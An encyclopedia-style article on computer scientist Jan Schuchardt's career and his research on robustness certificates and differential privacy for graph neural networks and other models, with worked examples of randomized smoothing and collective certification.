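# Jan Schuchardt: career and research on certifiable machine learning

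## Education, collaborators and present position

Jan Schuchardt is a computer scientist who works on provable guarantees for machine learning models. He earned all three of his degrees at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and is now a research scientist at the bank Morgan Stanley in London. His papers deal with robustness certificates, which prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's prediction, and differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. He began with robustness, often for models of networks and other graphs, and since 2024 he has published mainly on privacy.

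On his website, Schuchardt describes his subject as guarantees that hold both during training and at inference, when a trained model makes predictions. He is interested in structured data, such as the pixel grid of an image, the sequence of words in a text or the links of a social network. Most of his methods are probabilistic and add randomness to the training algorithm or the model's predictions, which makes statistical guarantees possible. The guarantee depends on where the randomness is added and which changes to the data are considered.

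### Education and doctorate

Schuchardt studied computer science at TUM, completing his bachelor's degree from 2015 to 2018 and his master's from 2018 to 2020. His university page lists the titles of both theses. His bachelor's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptation in Evolutionary Computation*, lies outside his later field. It concerns using trial-and-error learning to adjust search methods that repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. His master's thesis, *Collective Robustness Certificates*, shares its title with his first major paper, written with Bojchevski and colleagues and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2021. The paper gives a lower bound on how many of a model's predictions stay the same under a single shared perturbation.

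In 2021 Schuchardt became a doctoral student and employee in TUM's Data Analytics and Machine Learning group, under Stephan Günnemann. According to his CV from those years, he organized machine learning lectures with up to 1,500 students, held exercises on robustness, fairness and privacy, and advised thesis projects that led to conference papers. He also claims in the CV to have developed the first robustness certificate for models whose output stays the same under a group of transformations, such as rotations, and the first certificates for classifiers that make many predictions at once, as in labelling every pixel of an image. The CV also lists work with co-authors on attacks against neural networks that solve combinatorial problems, such as finding short tours. These attacks change a problem while keeping its correct answer known.

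He completed his doctorate in 2026 with the dissertation *Probabilistic Gray-Box Robustness Certification for Graph Neural Networks*. A "gray-box" certificate uses some facts about the model's structure but does not require full knowledge of its inner workings. He describes the dissertation as covering how probabilistic certificates of robustness relate to those of privacy, and ways to specialize them to graph neural networks.

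His website lists 15 papers besides his dissertation, and he is first or joint first author of seven. The earliest on privacy is a 2022 workshop paper, written with Morgane Ayle and others, about training graph neural networks privately. A 2025 workshop paper is about using less computation to estimate how well large language models withstand attacks.

### Morgan Stanley

Schuchardt first worked at Morgan Stanley as an intern, while he was still at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He did his part of the work on *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard et al., 2025) during that internship, according to the paper. It analyses how much private information can leak from a forecasting model trained on sequences such as traffic counts or hospital occupancy. Three of its six authors (Mina Dalirrooyfard,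 Anderson Schneider and Yuriy Nevmyvaka) belonged to the bank's Machine Learning Research department. According to TUM, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose the paper as a spotlight in 2025.

He now works in the same department. Morgan Stanley's *Machine Learning Research* page describes an applied laboratory that serves areas such as fixed income, investment management and electronic trading, collaborates with universities and publishes at conferences. Schuchardt continues to publish on trustworthy machine learning there. His applied work focuses on generative models for multivariate time series, including irregularly sampled ones. A generative model learns to produce new data that resemble its training data. A multivariate series tracks several quantities at once, and an irregularly sampled one has measurements at uneven intervals, such as prices recorded at each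 trade.

His 2026 papers confirm the move. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026) lists Morgan Stanley as his only affiliation, as does *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 preprint that is the latest dated record of the post. The TUM group's website still lists him in its staff menu, beside courses for summer 2026, but this entry looks outdated.

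### Collaborators

Stephan Günnemann supervised Schuchardt's doctorate and co-authored at least 13 of the 15 papers. He received his own doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 2012, worked at Carnegie Mellon University until 2015 and has been a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since 2016, according to TUM. In September 2023 he was also executive director of the Munich Data Science Institute, as Rinner (2023) reported. According to TUM's *Research* page, his group's two core directions are the reliability of machine learning and data whose parts depend on one another, such as graphs and sequences. Schuchardt's work combines the two.

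Aleksandar Bojchevski wrote five papers with Schuchardt between 2021 and 2023. He had completed his doctorate under Günnemann and stayed at TUM as a postdoctoral researcher, where he was still working at the time of the paper on collective certificates. By 2022 he had moved to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. He is now a full professor at the University of Cologne and leads its research group on trustworthy artificial intelligence. Before he worked with Schuchardt, he had published certificates for graphs with Günnemann in 2019 and 2020, so Schuchardt's master's thesis was part of research the group had already begun.

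Yan Scholten has written four papers with Schuchardt, the latest in 2026. Scholten was a master's student at TUM until 2022 and has been a doctoral student in Günnemann's group since September of that year. His master's thesis, like Schuchardt's, became a conference paper with almost the same title. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2022), written with Schuchardt and other colleagues, presents gray-box certificates for graph neural networks. Scholten's recent work is on large language models.

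Tom Wollschläger, who was a researcher in the same group, shared first authorship with Schuchardt on *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, which ICLR selected for a spotlight presentation in 2023. His Technical University of Munich page lists his interests as robustness, machine learning for graphs and molecules, and quantum computing. It also lists a 2020 master's thesis on certifying arbitrary classifiers.

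### Adversarial perturbations and robustness certificates

A classifier that is right about almost all ordinary inputs can still fail on one that somebody has deliberately altered. In the TUM dissertation *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Zügner (2022) defines adversarial attacks as small changes to the input data that an attacker crafts to mislead a model. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, might be a faint pattern laid over a photograph or a handful of false links in a social network.

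The attacker in these examples acts after training, so these are evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, and in a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the trained model's inputs. Most of Schuchardt's robustness papers concern evasion.

Attacking a model can prove that it has a weakness, but a failed attack proves little about its robustness, because a cleverer attacker might still succeed. A robustness certificate rules out every successful attack within a stated limit. Let f be the classifier, x an input, and B the set of everything an attacker could turn x into, for example all images within a certain distance of x. A certificate is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B.

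A perturbation outside B may still change the prediction. The proof also doesn't establish that the label f(x) is correct, since a model can give the same wrong label throughout B. Many certification methods are conservative, so a prediction they fail to certify may still be robust. Much of the research in this field, including Schuchardt's, tries to make these methods less conservative so that they can certify more predictions of the same model.

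### Randomized smoothing

Early methods derived certificates from a model's internal calculations, which is hard for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by changing how the model makes predictions. It adds random noise to each of many copies of the input x, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise added to each coordinate is usually an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

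Let q be the probability that the classifier gives the winning label on a noisy copy of x, and suppose that q is above one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change to x whose Euclidean length is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(q) with probability q. For σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius R is about 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by just under 0.64, or 10,000 pixel values by just under 0.0064 each, without changing the result.

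The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noise. The noisy copies of x form one cloud, and the noisy copies of an altered input x + d form another of the same shape, shifted by d. If d is short compared with σ, the clouds largely coincide, and no classifier can treat them very differently. The worst case can be calculated exactly. Among all regions of input space that hold a share q of the first cloud, the one with the smallest share of the second is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to d. That smallest share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖d‖/σ), where ‖d‖ is the length of d. In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability of the winning label from 0.9 to about 0.75 at worst. The probability can fall to one half, where another label might win, only if the change has a length of at least 0.64.

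The rule depends only on q and not on how the classifier works inside, so it is a black-box certificate that applies to any model. However, it must allow for the worst classifier compatible with q, even when the actual model could never behave so badly. Scholten and colleagues call the existing smoothing certificates for graph neural networks overly pessimistic for this reason.

More noise does not always increase the radius. If σ rises from 0.5 to 1 but q falls from 0.9 to 0.7 because the classifier handles the noise poorly, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.52. One usually cannot compute q exactly, so in practice one estimates a cautious lower bound from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, q is at least about 0.993 at 99.9 percent confidence, which limits the radius to about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Certifying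 a larger radius takes more samples, each of which requires another run of the model. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original classifier may change its answer under a much smaller perturbation.

### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. Each node has attributes, such as the words in the paper. A graph neural network (GNN) uses the links and attributes to predict, for instance, each paper's subject.

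Most GNNs work by passing messages in rounds. Each node starts with a vector of numbers that describes its attributes. In each round, the model adds or averages the vectors of the node's neighbours, combines the result with the node's own vector and passes this through a small neural network to get a new vector. After one round, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours, and after two it also depends on their neighbours. The model uses the last vector to make its prediction.

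An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without altering the node itself. The same mechanism also limits the damage, because in a network with two rounds where every node has ten links, at most 100 other nodes can influence a given prediction, however large the graph is. A certificate that takes this limit into account can prove more than one that ignores it.

Gaussian noise suits attributes that can take any numerical value, but a link in a graph either exists or does not, so smoothing for graph structure deletes or inserts links at random. The certificate then covers a number of changed links rather than a distance. Bojchevski, Johannes Gasteiger and Günnemann published such a method for discrete data in 2020.

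### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also rests on randomness, and it too compares what an algorithm does with two nearly identical inputs. Here the input is a whole dataset. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record, and let M be a randomized algorithm, such as a training procedure that adds noise. In the definition that Schuchardt and Kalinin use, which goes back to Cynthia Dwork's work of 2006, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

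Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs. In words: whatever outcome one has in mind, changing one record can raise its probability by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. The condition covers both orders of the two datasets, so it also limits how far the probability can fall.

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. For ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so if an outcome has a probability of 1 percent without a certain patient's record, its probability with the record is at most about 2.72 percent plus δ. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 percent plus δ, so someone who sees the trained model can learn very little about whether the patient's record was in the data. Stronger privacy usually requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

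The privacy loss L is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under D and its probability under D′. The inequality holds for this pair when the average of max(1 − e^(ε−L), 0) over the outputs of M(D), called the hockey-stick divergence, is at most δ. Schuchardt and Kalinin point out that δ is not the probability that the stricter guarantee, the one with δ = 0, fails. An output whose loss is only slightly above ε adds very little to the average. For example, if L exceeds ε by 0.1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays below ε, the average is 0.1 · (1 − e^−0.1), or about 0.0095, which is roughly a tenth of the probability that the loss exceeds ε.

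The definition does not specify what counts as one record. In a hospital's data, a record might be a single visit or everything the hospital holds about a patient, and the second choice places a much stricter requirement on the algorithm. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the population as a whole. A model can learn from thousands of records that a certain treatment works and apply this to a patient whose record it never received.

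## Certifying many predictions at once

### The trouble with separate certificates

Many models make a large number of predictions from one input, such as a segmentation model that labels every pixel of an image. An attacker may want to change one particular label or as many labels as possible. Before 2021, certificates for graph neural networks covered one node at a time.

One can still assess a whole graph with single-node certificates by certifying each node separately and counting the successes. This count is valid but often far too low, because this method allows a different altered graph for each node. In reality, all the predictions come from the same graph. An attacker who uses the available changes in one place has none left for elsewhere, and an attack on one node may need a link that must be absent for an attack on another.

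Let f_n(G) be the prediction for node n in the graph G, and let B be the set of graphs that the attacker could turn G into. The number of predictions that survive the worst attack is

min over G′ in B of Σ_n 1[f_n(G′) = f_n(G)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Separate certification moves the minimum inside the sum, so that each node faces its own worst graph. Computing the minimum exactly is usually infeasible. In the 2021 paper on collective certificates, Schuchardt and colleagues gave the first lower bound on it that takes the single shared graph into account.

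### The collective certificate

In the simplest case, each node has yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a paper contains a certain word, and the attacker may delete at most r attributes in the whole graph.

The method starts by using an existing technique to compute a base certificate for each node. The certificate for node n gives a number p_n, the smallest number of deletions for which the technique can no longer prove that the node's prediction stays the same. If p_n is 3, no two deletions can change the prediction, but three might.

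The method also uses the receptive field, the part of the graph that can influence a prediction. With two rounds of message passing, also called layers, the field extends two links from the node. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that one only has to compare p_n with the number of deletions inside the receptive field of node n. Undoing all the changes outside the field cannot affect the prediction for n, and the base certificate covers the changes that remain.

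The attacker now has to divide one budget among many fields. Let b_m be the number of attributes deleted at node m, R_n the receptive field of node n, and N the number of nodes under attack. The certificate is the solution of an integer program:

minimize N − Σ_n t_n

subject to Σ_{m in R_n} b_m ≥ p_n · t_n for every n, and Σ_m b_m ≤ r.

Each b_m is a whole number and each t_n is 0 or 1. The first condition allows t_n to be 1, meaning that prediction n may be lost, only if the number of deletions in the field of n reaches p_n. The minimum is the number of predictions that survive even the attacker's best division of the budget.

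Suppose that the receptive fields of nodes A and B do not overlap, that breaking either prediction takes at least 3 changes, and that the attacker can make 4. Certifying each node separately guarantees neither prediction, because 4 changes are enough to break either one. But breaking both takes 6 changes, 3 in each field. The integer program therefore returns 1, meaning that at least one prediction survives, although the attacker can choose which. If the fields overlapped and the attacker could make 3 changes in the shared part, the guarantee would drop to zero.

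Solving the integer program can take days, so in practice the method allows fractional values, which gives a linear program that is much faster to solve. Fractional values give the attacker more options, so the result can fall but never rise, and the guarantee stays valid. In the example, the attacker makes 2 changes in each field and gets two thirds of a success against each node, so the linear program returns 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. Since the number of surviving predictions is a whole number, at least one is still guaranteed to survive.

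The loss can be larger. If 100 nodes with p_n = 3 all had the same field, an attacker with 2 changes could not break any of them, but the linear program would guarantee only 34 of them. Taking the better of the separate and the collective result avoids this loss.

The full method handles additions and deletions of both attributes and links. A single number p_n is then not enough, so the method stores every minimal combination of changes that the base certificate cannot rule out as changing the prediction. It can also assume limits on the changes at each node and on the number of nodes the attacker controls, even if the base certificate has no such limits.

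If the base certificates come from randomized smoothing for graphs, the integer program gives the tightest bound possible from the smoothed model's output probabilities and receptive fields alone. Schuchardt and colleagues prove this by constructing a classifier with the same probabilities and receptive fields for which an attack can change exactly as many predictions as the program allows.

The advantage over separate certification depends on small receptive fields, which must include everything that could influence a prediction after an attack. If an attacker can add links, a single new link can bring any node within reach of any other, so every field covers the whole graph and the advantage disappears. Schuchardt and colleagues consider adding links less relevant in practice than deleting them.

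### The Citeseer result

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the linear program on three citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 nodes), Citeseer (2,110) and PubMed (19,717), and on two smaller graphs of text collections, Reuters and WebKB. They used five types of two-layer graph neural network. The main one was the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model that averages over each node's neighbours. They set aside 40 nodes per class for training and validation, certified the rest and repeated each experiment five times. For the baseline, they counted the predictions that the same base certificates could certify separately.

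| Dataset | Attribute changes | Base certificate | Average, separate | Average, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Deletions | Randomized smoothing | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Reuters | Deletions | Randomized smoothing | 6.54 | 265.62 |
| WebKB | Deletions | Randomized smoothing | 8.08 | 309.32 |
| Citeseer | Additions | Analysis of the network's weights | 17.12 | 971.36 |

The rise from 7 to 351 on Citeseer is the paper's best-known result, but it is easy to misread. Let ω(r) be the certified ratio, the share of test nodes whose predictions provably survive when the attacker may make r changes in the whole graph. The average in the table is

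Σ_r r · ω(r) / Σ_r ω(r).

This is an average of the attacker's budgets, weighted by the share of nodes certified at each budget. It differs from the number of changes an average node withstands and gives great weight to large budgets at which only a few nodes are still certified. If a certificate covers 90 percent of nodes up to 10 deletions and the other 10 percent up to 1,000, the average node withstands 109 deletions, but the formula gives about 455. The Citeseer figures thus show that the collective certificate still guarantees some predictions at budgets where separate certification guarantees none, not that it protects 49 times as many nodes. The certified ratio also counts wrong predictions, as long as they stay the same.

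In another experiment, on Cora-ML, the attacker could delete both attributes and links. The separate count certified at least half of the nodes for up to 6 attribute deletions, while the collective certificate did so for up to 39.

Better base certificates also gave better collective ones. With 21 attribute deletions on Cora-ML, the method certified 76.9 percent of predictions for the GCN and 88.3 percent for a model that limits the influence of outlying neighbours. It certified only 74 percent for RGCN, another model meant to resist attacks.

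Computing one certificate for attribute deletions took 0.29 seconds on Citeseer, 2 seconds on Cora and 336 seconds on PubMed, not counting the time for the base certificates. The integer program took up to 94 hours on Cora, so Schuchardt and colleagues could compare it with the linear program only for budgets of up to about a dozen changes. At those budgets, the linear program certified at most 4.3 percent fewer predictions. The difference at budgets of several hundred changes is unknown. The certificates based on randomized smoothing hold with 99 percent confidence and use a million random samples per graph.

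### Localized randomized smoothing

The 2021 method is no better than separate certification when every output depends on the whole input, as in many image models and in graph neural networks with many layers. Such a model may still rely mostly on nearby pixels or nodes for a given prediction. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, call this soft locality and extend the collective certificate to use it.

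Ordinary randomized smoothing applies the same amount of noise everywhere. Localized smoothing gives each output its own noise pattern, with less noise on the parts of the input that matter most for that output. To label the pixels of an image, the method divides the image into a grid. For the top right cell, it smooths the model with weak noise in that cell and increasingly strong noise further away. It does the same for every other cell and joins the results. The weak noise nearby keeps the labels accurate, and the strong noise far away makes them robust to distant changes.

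The base certificate for output n now depends on where the changes are. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_d at pixel value d, the prediction is certain to stay the same if

Σ_d (x′_d − x_d)² / σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))²,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and q the probability of the winning label under noise. If all the σ_d are equal, this is the usual certificate with radius σ · Φ⁻¹(q). Otherwise, a change counts for more where the noise is weak.

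An attacker who wants to change outputs in different parts of the image must therefore divide the budget again. Suppose an image has a left and a right half with one output each, and each output uses noise of 0.25 in its own half and 1 in the other. Suppose also that q is about 0.84 for both, which makes the right-hand side 1. A squared change of size a in the left half and c in the right half breaks the left certificate if 16a + c ≥ 1 and the right certificate if a + 16c ≥ 1. Breaking one certificate takes a squared change of at least 1/16, or a length of 0.25. Breaking both takes at least 2/17 in total, or a length of about 0.34. If the attacker is limited to a length of 0.3, certifying each prediction separately guarantees nothing, but certifying them together guarantees that at least one stays the same.

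Finding the worst division for thousands of pixels is again an integer program with a linear relaxation. Outputs in the same grid cell share a noise pattern, and rounding the base certificates down to a limited number of values keeps the program small. The 2021 certificate for smoothed models is the special case in which the noise outside the receptive field is infinitely strong.

The theorem guarantees that the number of surviving predictions is at least the solution of this program. It does not guarantee that localized smoothing will do better than ordinary smoothing, which might reach the same robustness without losing accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether localized smoothing is worthwhile for a particular model.

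### Results on images and graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on 100 images from the Pascal-VOC dataset with U-Net, a common segmentation model. They compared it mainly with SegCertify, which applies the same noise everywhere and certifies each pixel separately. They measured label quality by mean intersection over union (mIOU), the overlap between predicted and true regions. They defined the average certifiable radius as the area under the curve of certified accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are both correct and certified. The 2021 paper defined the radius differently, so the two papers' averages are not comparable.

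With a grid of 15 cells and 10,240 noisy images per cell, localized smoothing traded off quality and robustness better than SegCertify for all models with an mIOU above 35.3 percent. In one comparison, SegCertify had an average radius of 0.24 at an mIOU of 46.3 percent, while localized smoothing reached 0.25 with an mIOU 6.1 percentage points higher. Much of the robustness came from combining the base certificates through a linear program. For one noise setting, the base certificates alone gave no guarantees for changes longer than 0.45, while the linear program gave guarantees up to 1.15.

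This comparison gave localized smoothing 15 times as many noisy images in total. When SegCertify was also given 153,600, it did better for most noise settings, and localized smoothing kept an advantage only for some of the most accurate models. More samples allow a tighter estimate of q, and localized smoothing has to divide its samples among the cells. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), even ordinary smoothing takes too many samples to naively certify all the pixels of an image together.

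On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, localized smoothing with equal numbers of noisy images gave stronger certificates only for DeepLabv3 models with an mIOU below 11 percent, which are of little practical use. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that DeepLabv3 may be less local than U-Net, or that the grid did not match the model's locality. They had also trained the models with uniform noise to save computing time, which may have put localized smoothing at a disadvantage.

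The method did better on graphs. On Citeseer, Schuchardt and colleagues used APPNP, a graph neural network that combines predictions from the entire graph. They divided the graph into five clusters and randomly deleted more attributes in clusters with fewer links to the cluster they were labelling. With the same total number of samples, localized smoothing reached up to three times the average radius of ordinary smoothing for attribute deletions, and its most accurate model was about 7 percentage points more accurate.

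Part of this gain comes from the paper's new base certificate for binary data rather than from shared budgets. The certificate uses the mean and variance of the model's scores and is much faster when there are many noise levels. Even with equal noise everywhere, it outperformed the older certificate for deletions. It is weaker for added attributes, where some ordinary smoothed models were more robust in tests with a six-layer GCN. On Cora-ML, localized smoothing increased the average radius for deletions by 20 percent but reduced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

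Running the model on noisy inputs takes nearly all the computing time. For U-Net, this took about 70 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 processor, and the linear program took 1.8 seconds for each budget. For DeepLabv3, running the model took about 20 minutes, and the linear program took 2.8 seconds.

### Later collective certificates

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, extended collective certification to attackers who add new nodes to a graph, such as fake accounts in a social network. New nodes bring new links, so the receptive fields cannot be fixed in advance. The paper cites research that found such attacks easier to carry out and more powerful than changes to existing links, which makes this gap in the 2021 method more serious.

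Lai and colleagues' method deletes nodes and links at random and builds on the message-interception certificates that Schuchardt developed with Scholten. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that a message from any new node reaches a given target. If this bound is at least half the gap between the probabilities of the target's two most likely labels, the method assumes the attacker can change the target's label. The attacker's choices of new links are variables in the optimization. For two-layer networks, some of these variables are multiplied together, and Lai and colleagues replace the products with linear constraints.

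Lai and colleagues certified 100 correctly classified nodes at a time. On Citeseer, with 140 new nodes that had up to four links each, the collective certificate guaranteed 81.2 percent of the predictions in about a minute, while separate certification guaranteed none. With 20 new nodes and the same smoothing, separate certification guaranteed all the predictions and the collective certificate guaranteed 97 percent. The researchers attribute the collective certificate's lower result to the linear relaxation and recommend combining both certificates.

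The shared budget matters in poisoning attacks too, because an attacker usually has to use one altered training set to mislead a model about all test nodes. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) consider attackers who change training labels. An extremely wide neural network learns in the same way as a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier, so they can describe the attack and the training in a single integer program. Solving it gives the exact worst case for infinitely wide networks without any base certificates.

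On a version of Cora-ML with two classes and 20 labelled nodes, separate certification guaranteed no predictions once the attacker could change 4 labels. The collective certificate guaranteed predictions for over 40 percent of the 50 test nodes with each graph neural network tested. With 2 changed labels, APPNP was the most robust model under separate certification, but a simplified GCN was under collective certification. Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that the robustness of several models hardly fell between 4 and 5 changed labels, and could not explain why.

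Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that this exact method scales to only 100 to 200 training labels. They instead divide the labels or links among many models and take a majority vote, so changing one label, or adding or deleting one link, affects only one model. To make up for the sparse data, each model also trains on labels or links that the method generates. This approach works for ordinary networks and larger graphs, but it certifies each node separately and does not take into account that the attacker's budget is shared across nodes.

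## Certificates that use a model's structure and symmetry

The collective certificate gets its strength from the fact that distant nodes cannot influence a prediction in a graph neural network (GNN). Gray-box certification extends this idea to other known properties of models. A black-box certificate has to allow for every classifier with the same q, the probability of the winning label under noise. Each further fact about the model rules out some of these classifiers, which can strengthen the guarantee and never weakens it. White-box certificates analyse the model's weights and calculations, but researchers usually have to derive a new one for each type of model. A gray-box certificate holds for every model with the stated property.

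### Intercepting an attacker's messages

In a graph neural network (GNN), an attacker's node can influence other nodes' predictions only by sending messages. Scholten and colleagues use this in message-interception smoothing. They assume an attacker who controls a few nodes, such as accounts in a social network, and can change all of those nodes' attributes but not the graph's links. Earlier GNN certificates covered only a few changed attributes in the entire graph, so they are of little use against this attacker when a single node has thousands of attributes.

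The method deletes each link with probability p_d and masks all the attributes of each node with probability p_a. It runs the GNN on many such copies of the graph and returns the most common label. The certificate assumes that the attacker can dictate the prediction whenever at least one message from a controlled node arrives. If this happens with probability Δ, the attack can change the probability of any label by at most Δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if

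p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

If a single path of k links connects the attacker's node to the target, a message arrives only if all k links survive and the attacker's node is unmasked:

Δ = (1 − p_d)^k · (1 − p_a).

In an example with p_d = 0.3, p_a = 0.8, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.35, the gap between the labels is 0.25, and the certificate holds only if this gap exceeds 2Δ. For a direct neighbour, Δ is 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14, so the certificate fails because 2Δ is 0.28. For a node two links away, Δ is 0.49 · 0.2 = 0.098, so the certificate holds because 2Δ is 0.196. If the attacker controls two such nodes, Δ rises to 1 − 0.902², or about 0.19, and the certificate fails again.

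Real graphs often have several paths between two nodes, in which case the method uses an upper bound on Δ. For a single attacking node, this bound is exact in networks with one or two layers. Removing links helps because it reduces the number of paths. On Cora-ML, removing about 8 percent of the links clearly increased the share of predictions certified against attackers two links away, while accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. The proof assumes that the attacker acts after the links are removed.

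The certificates also need little computation. In one setting on Cora-ML, 2,000 random samples were enough and took 17 seconds, while the 2020 method of Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann used a million samples and took up to 25 minutes. One reason may be that extra samples soon stop helping, because no guarantee is possible once Δ reaches one half, a limit that Gaussian smoothing does not have. With masking alone and p_a = 0.85, Δ is about 0.48 for four attacking nodes and 0.56 for five, so the certificate cannot cover five nodes even if every noisy copy receives the same label.

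An attacker who can add links could also send many more messages, and the certificate covers this only if the altered links are known. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes this restriction with a method that uses message passing but no random noise. It divides the graph's links among many subgraphs using a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns items to groups. The GNN classifies the target in each subgraph, and the most common result becomes the prediction. If the vote is 70 to 30, an attack that changes 19 votes still leaves a majority of 51 to 49.

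A new node with many links could affect many subgraphs at once. To prevent this, Li and Wang treat each link as two one-way links and put all the outgoing links of a node into the same subgraph. A new node can then change only one vote, however many links it has. With this division, their method correctly classified about 70 percent of test nodes with a guarantee that those predictions would not change if an attacker altered up to 200 nodes and links in total. They also applied it to an Amazon purchasing graph with 2 million nodes.

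*AGNNCert* covers a wider range of attacks than message interception, and its guarantees hold with certainty rather than 99 percent confidence, but the GNN has to classify each node from subgraphs that contain only a fraction of the links. Li and Wang leave message interception out of their overview of earlier certificates. The two methods were tested in different experiments, so the results do not show which works better. Both methods certify each node separately. Scholten and colleagues expected a large gain from combining theirs with collective certificates, because an attacker cannot control a direct neighbour of every node at once.

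### Adding noise to part of the input

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines adding noise to an input with masking random parts of it. If an attacker can change only three pixels, adding noise to the whole image lowers accuracy more than necessary. Masking random pixels leaves the others intact but discards all the information in the masked ones. The paper treats an input as a table in which each row is a pixel or a graph node. It assumes that the attacker can alter at most r rows and that the total change has a length of at most ε.

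The method selects each row with probability p and adds noise only to the selected rows. It also appends a column to the table that marks which rows it selected. A noisy copy of the original can match a noisy copy of the altered input only if the method has selected every altered row, which has probability p^r. Otherwise, at least one altered row remains visible without noise, and a worst-case classifier could tell the two inputs apart. The certificate therefore gives up a probability of Δ = 1 − p^r and applies an existing smoothing certificate to the rest. For Gaussian noise, the prediction stays the same if

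ε < σ · [Φ⁻¹((q − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ)))].

With p = 0.85, r = 3 and q = 0.95, Δ is about 0.39 and the limit is about 0.50σ. Setting p to 1 gives ordinary smoothing, with a limit of 1.64σ, so hierarchical smoothing gives a weaker guarantee for the same q and σ. It is worthwhile only if the clean rows raise q or let the model tolerate stronger noise.

Scholten and colleagues compared many noise settings for a ResNet50 model on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, with an attacker who could change three pixels by a total length of 0.35. They also tested a GNN on Cora-ML, where the attacker could delete up to 40 attributes of one node. Adding noise everywhere gave higher accuracy but weaker guarantees than masking. Hierarchical smoothing offered better combinations of accuracy and robustness than either, especially when the attacker could make large changes to a few rows. The best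 p depends on the task, the dataset and r, so users have to tune it. Later privacy proofs reuse the construction.

### How invariance extends a guarantee

A point cloud is a list of points in space, such as a laser scan of a chair. Rotating the scan does not change what it shows, and some models are invariant to rotation, meaning they always give the rotated cloud the same label. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses this property to prove robustness against arbitrary changes to the points, not only rotations.

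If a model is invariant to rotation, an ordinary certificate for its prediction also holds for every rotated version of the inputs it covers. To check an altered point cloud, one rotates it to match the original as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. For a model that is invariant to shifts, one subtracts the average shift instead. If an attacker moves two points on a line by 3.0 and 3.2, the change has a length of 4.39, but only 0.14 remains after subtracting the average shift of 3.1. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 therefore covers this attack.

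This is an orbit-based certificate, where an input's orbit is the set of all its transformed versions. It requires both the original model and the smoothed model to be invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions preserves invariance to rotations, reflections, shifts and reordering of the points.

They also derive the strongest guarantee possible given q and the invariance. This tight certificate is identical to the orbit-based one for shifts, but for rotations it is strictly stronger unless the altered cloud is an exact rotation of the original. The worst classifier in ordinary Gaussian smoothing has a flat boundary and is not invariant to rotation, so the proof can exclude it. The worst remaining classifier averages over all rotations.

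The gain is large only for clouds that are small compared with the noise. A cloud's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. With σ = 0.5, q = 0.8 and a norm of 0.01, the tight certificate covered stretching by up to 0.73, and the orbit-based one covered up to about 0.4. Real clouds are much larger, with an average norm of 10.67 for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects. Models kept an accuracy above 50 percent only with comparatively weak noise.

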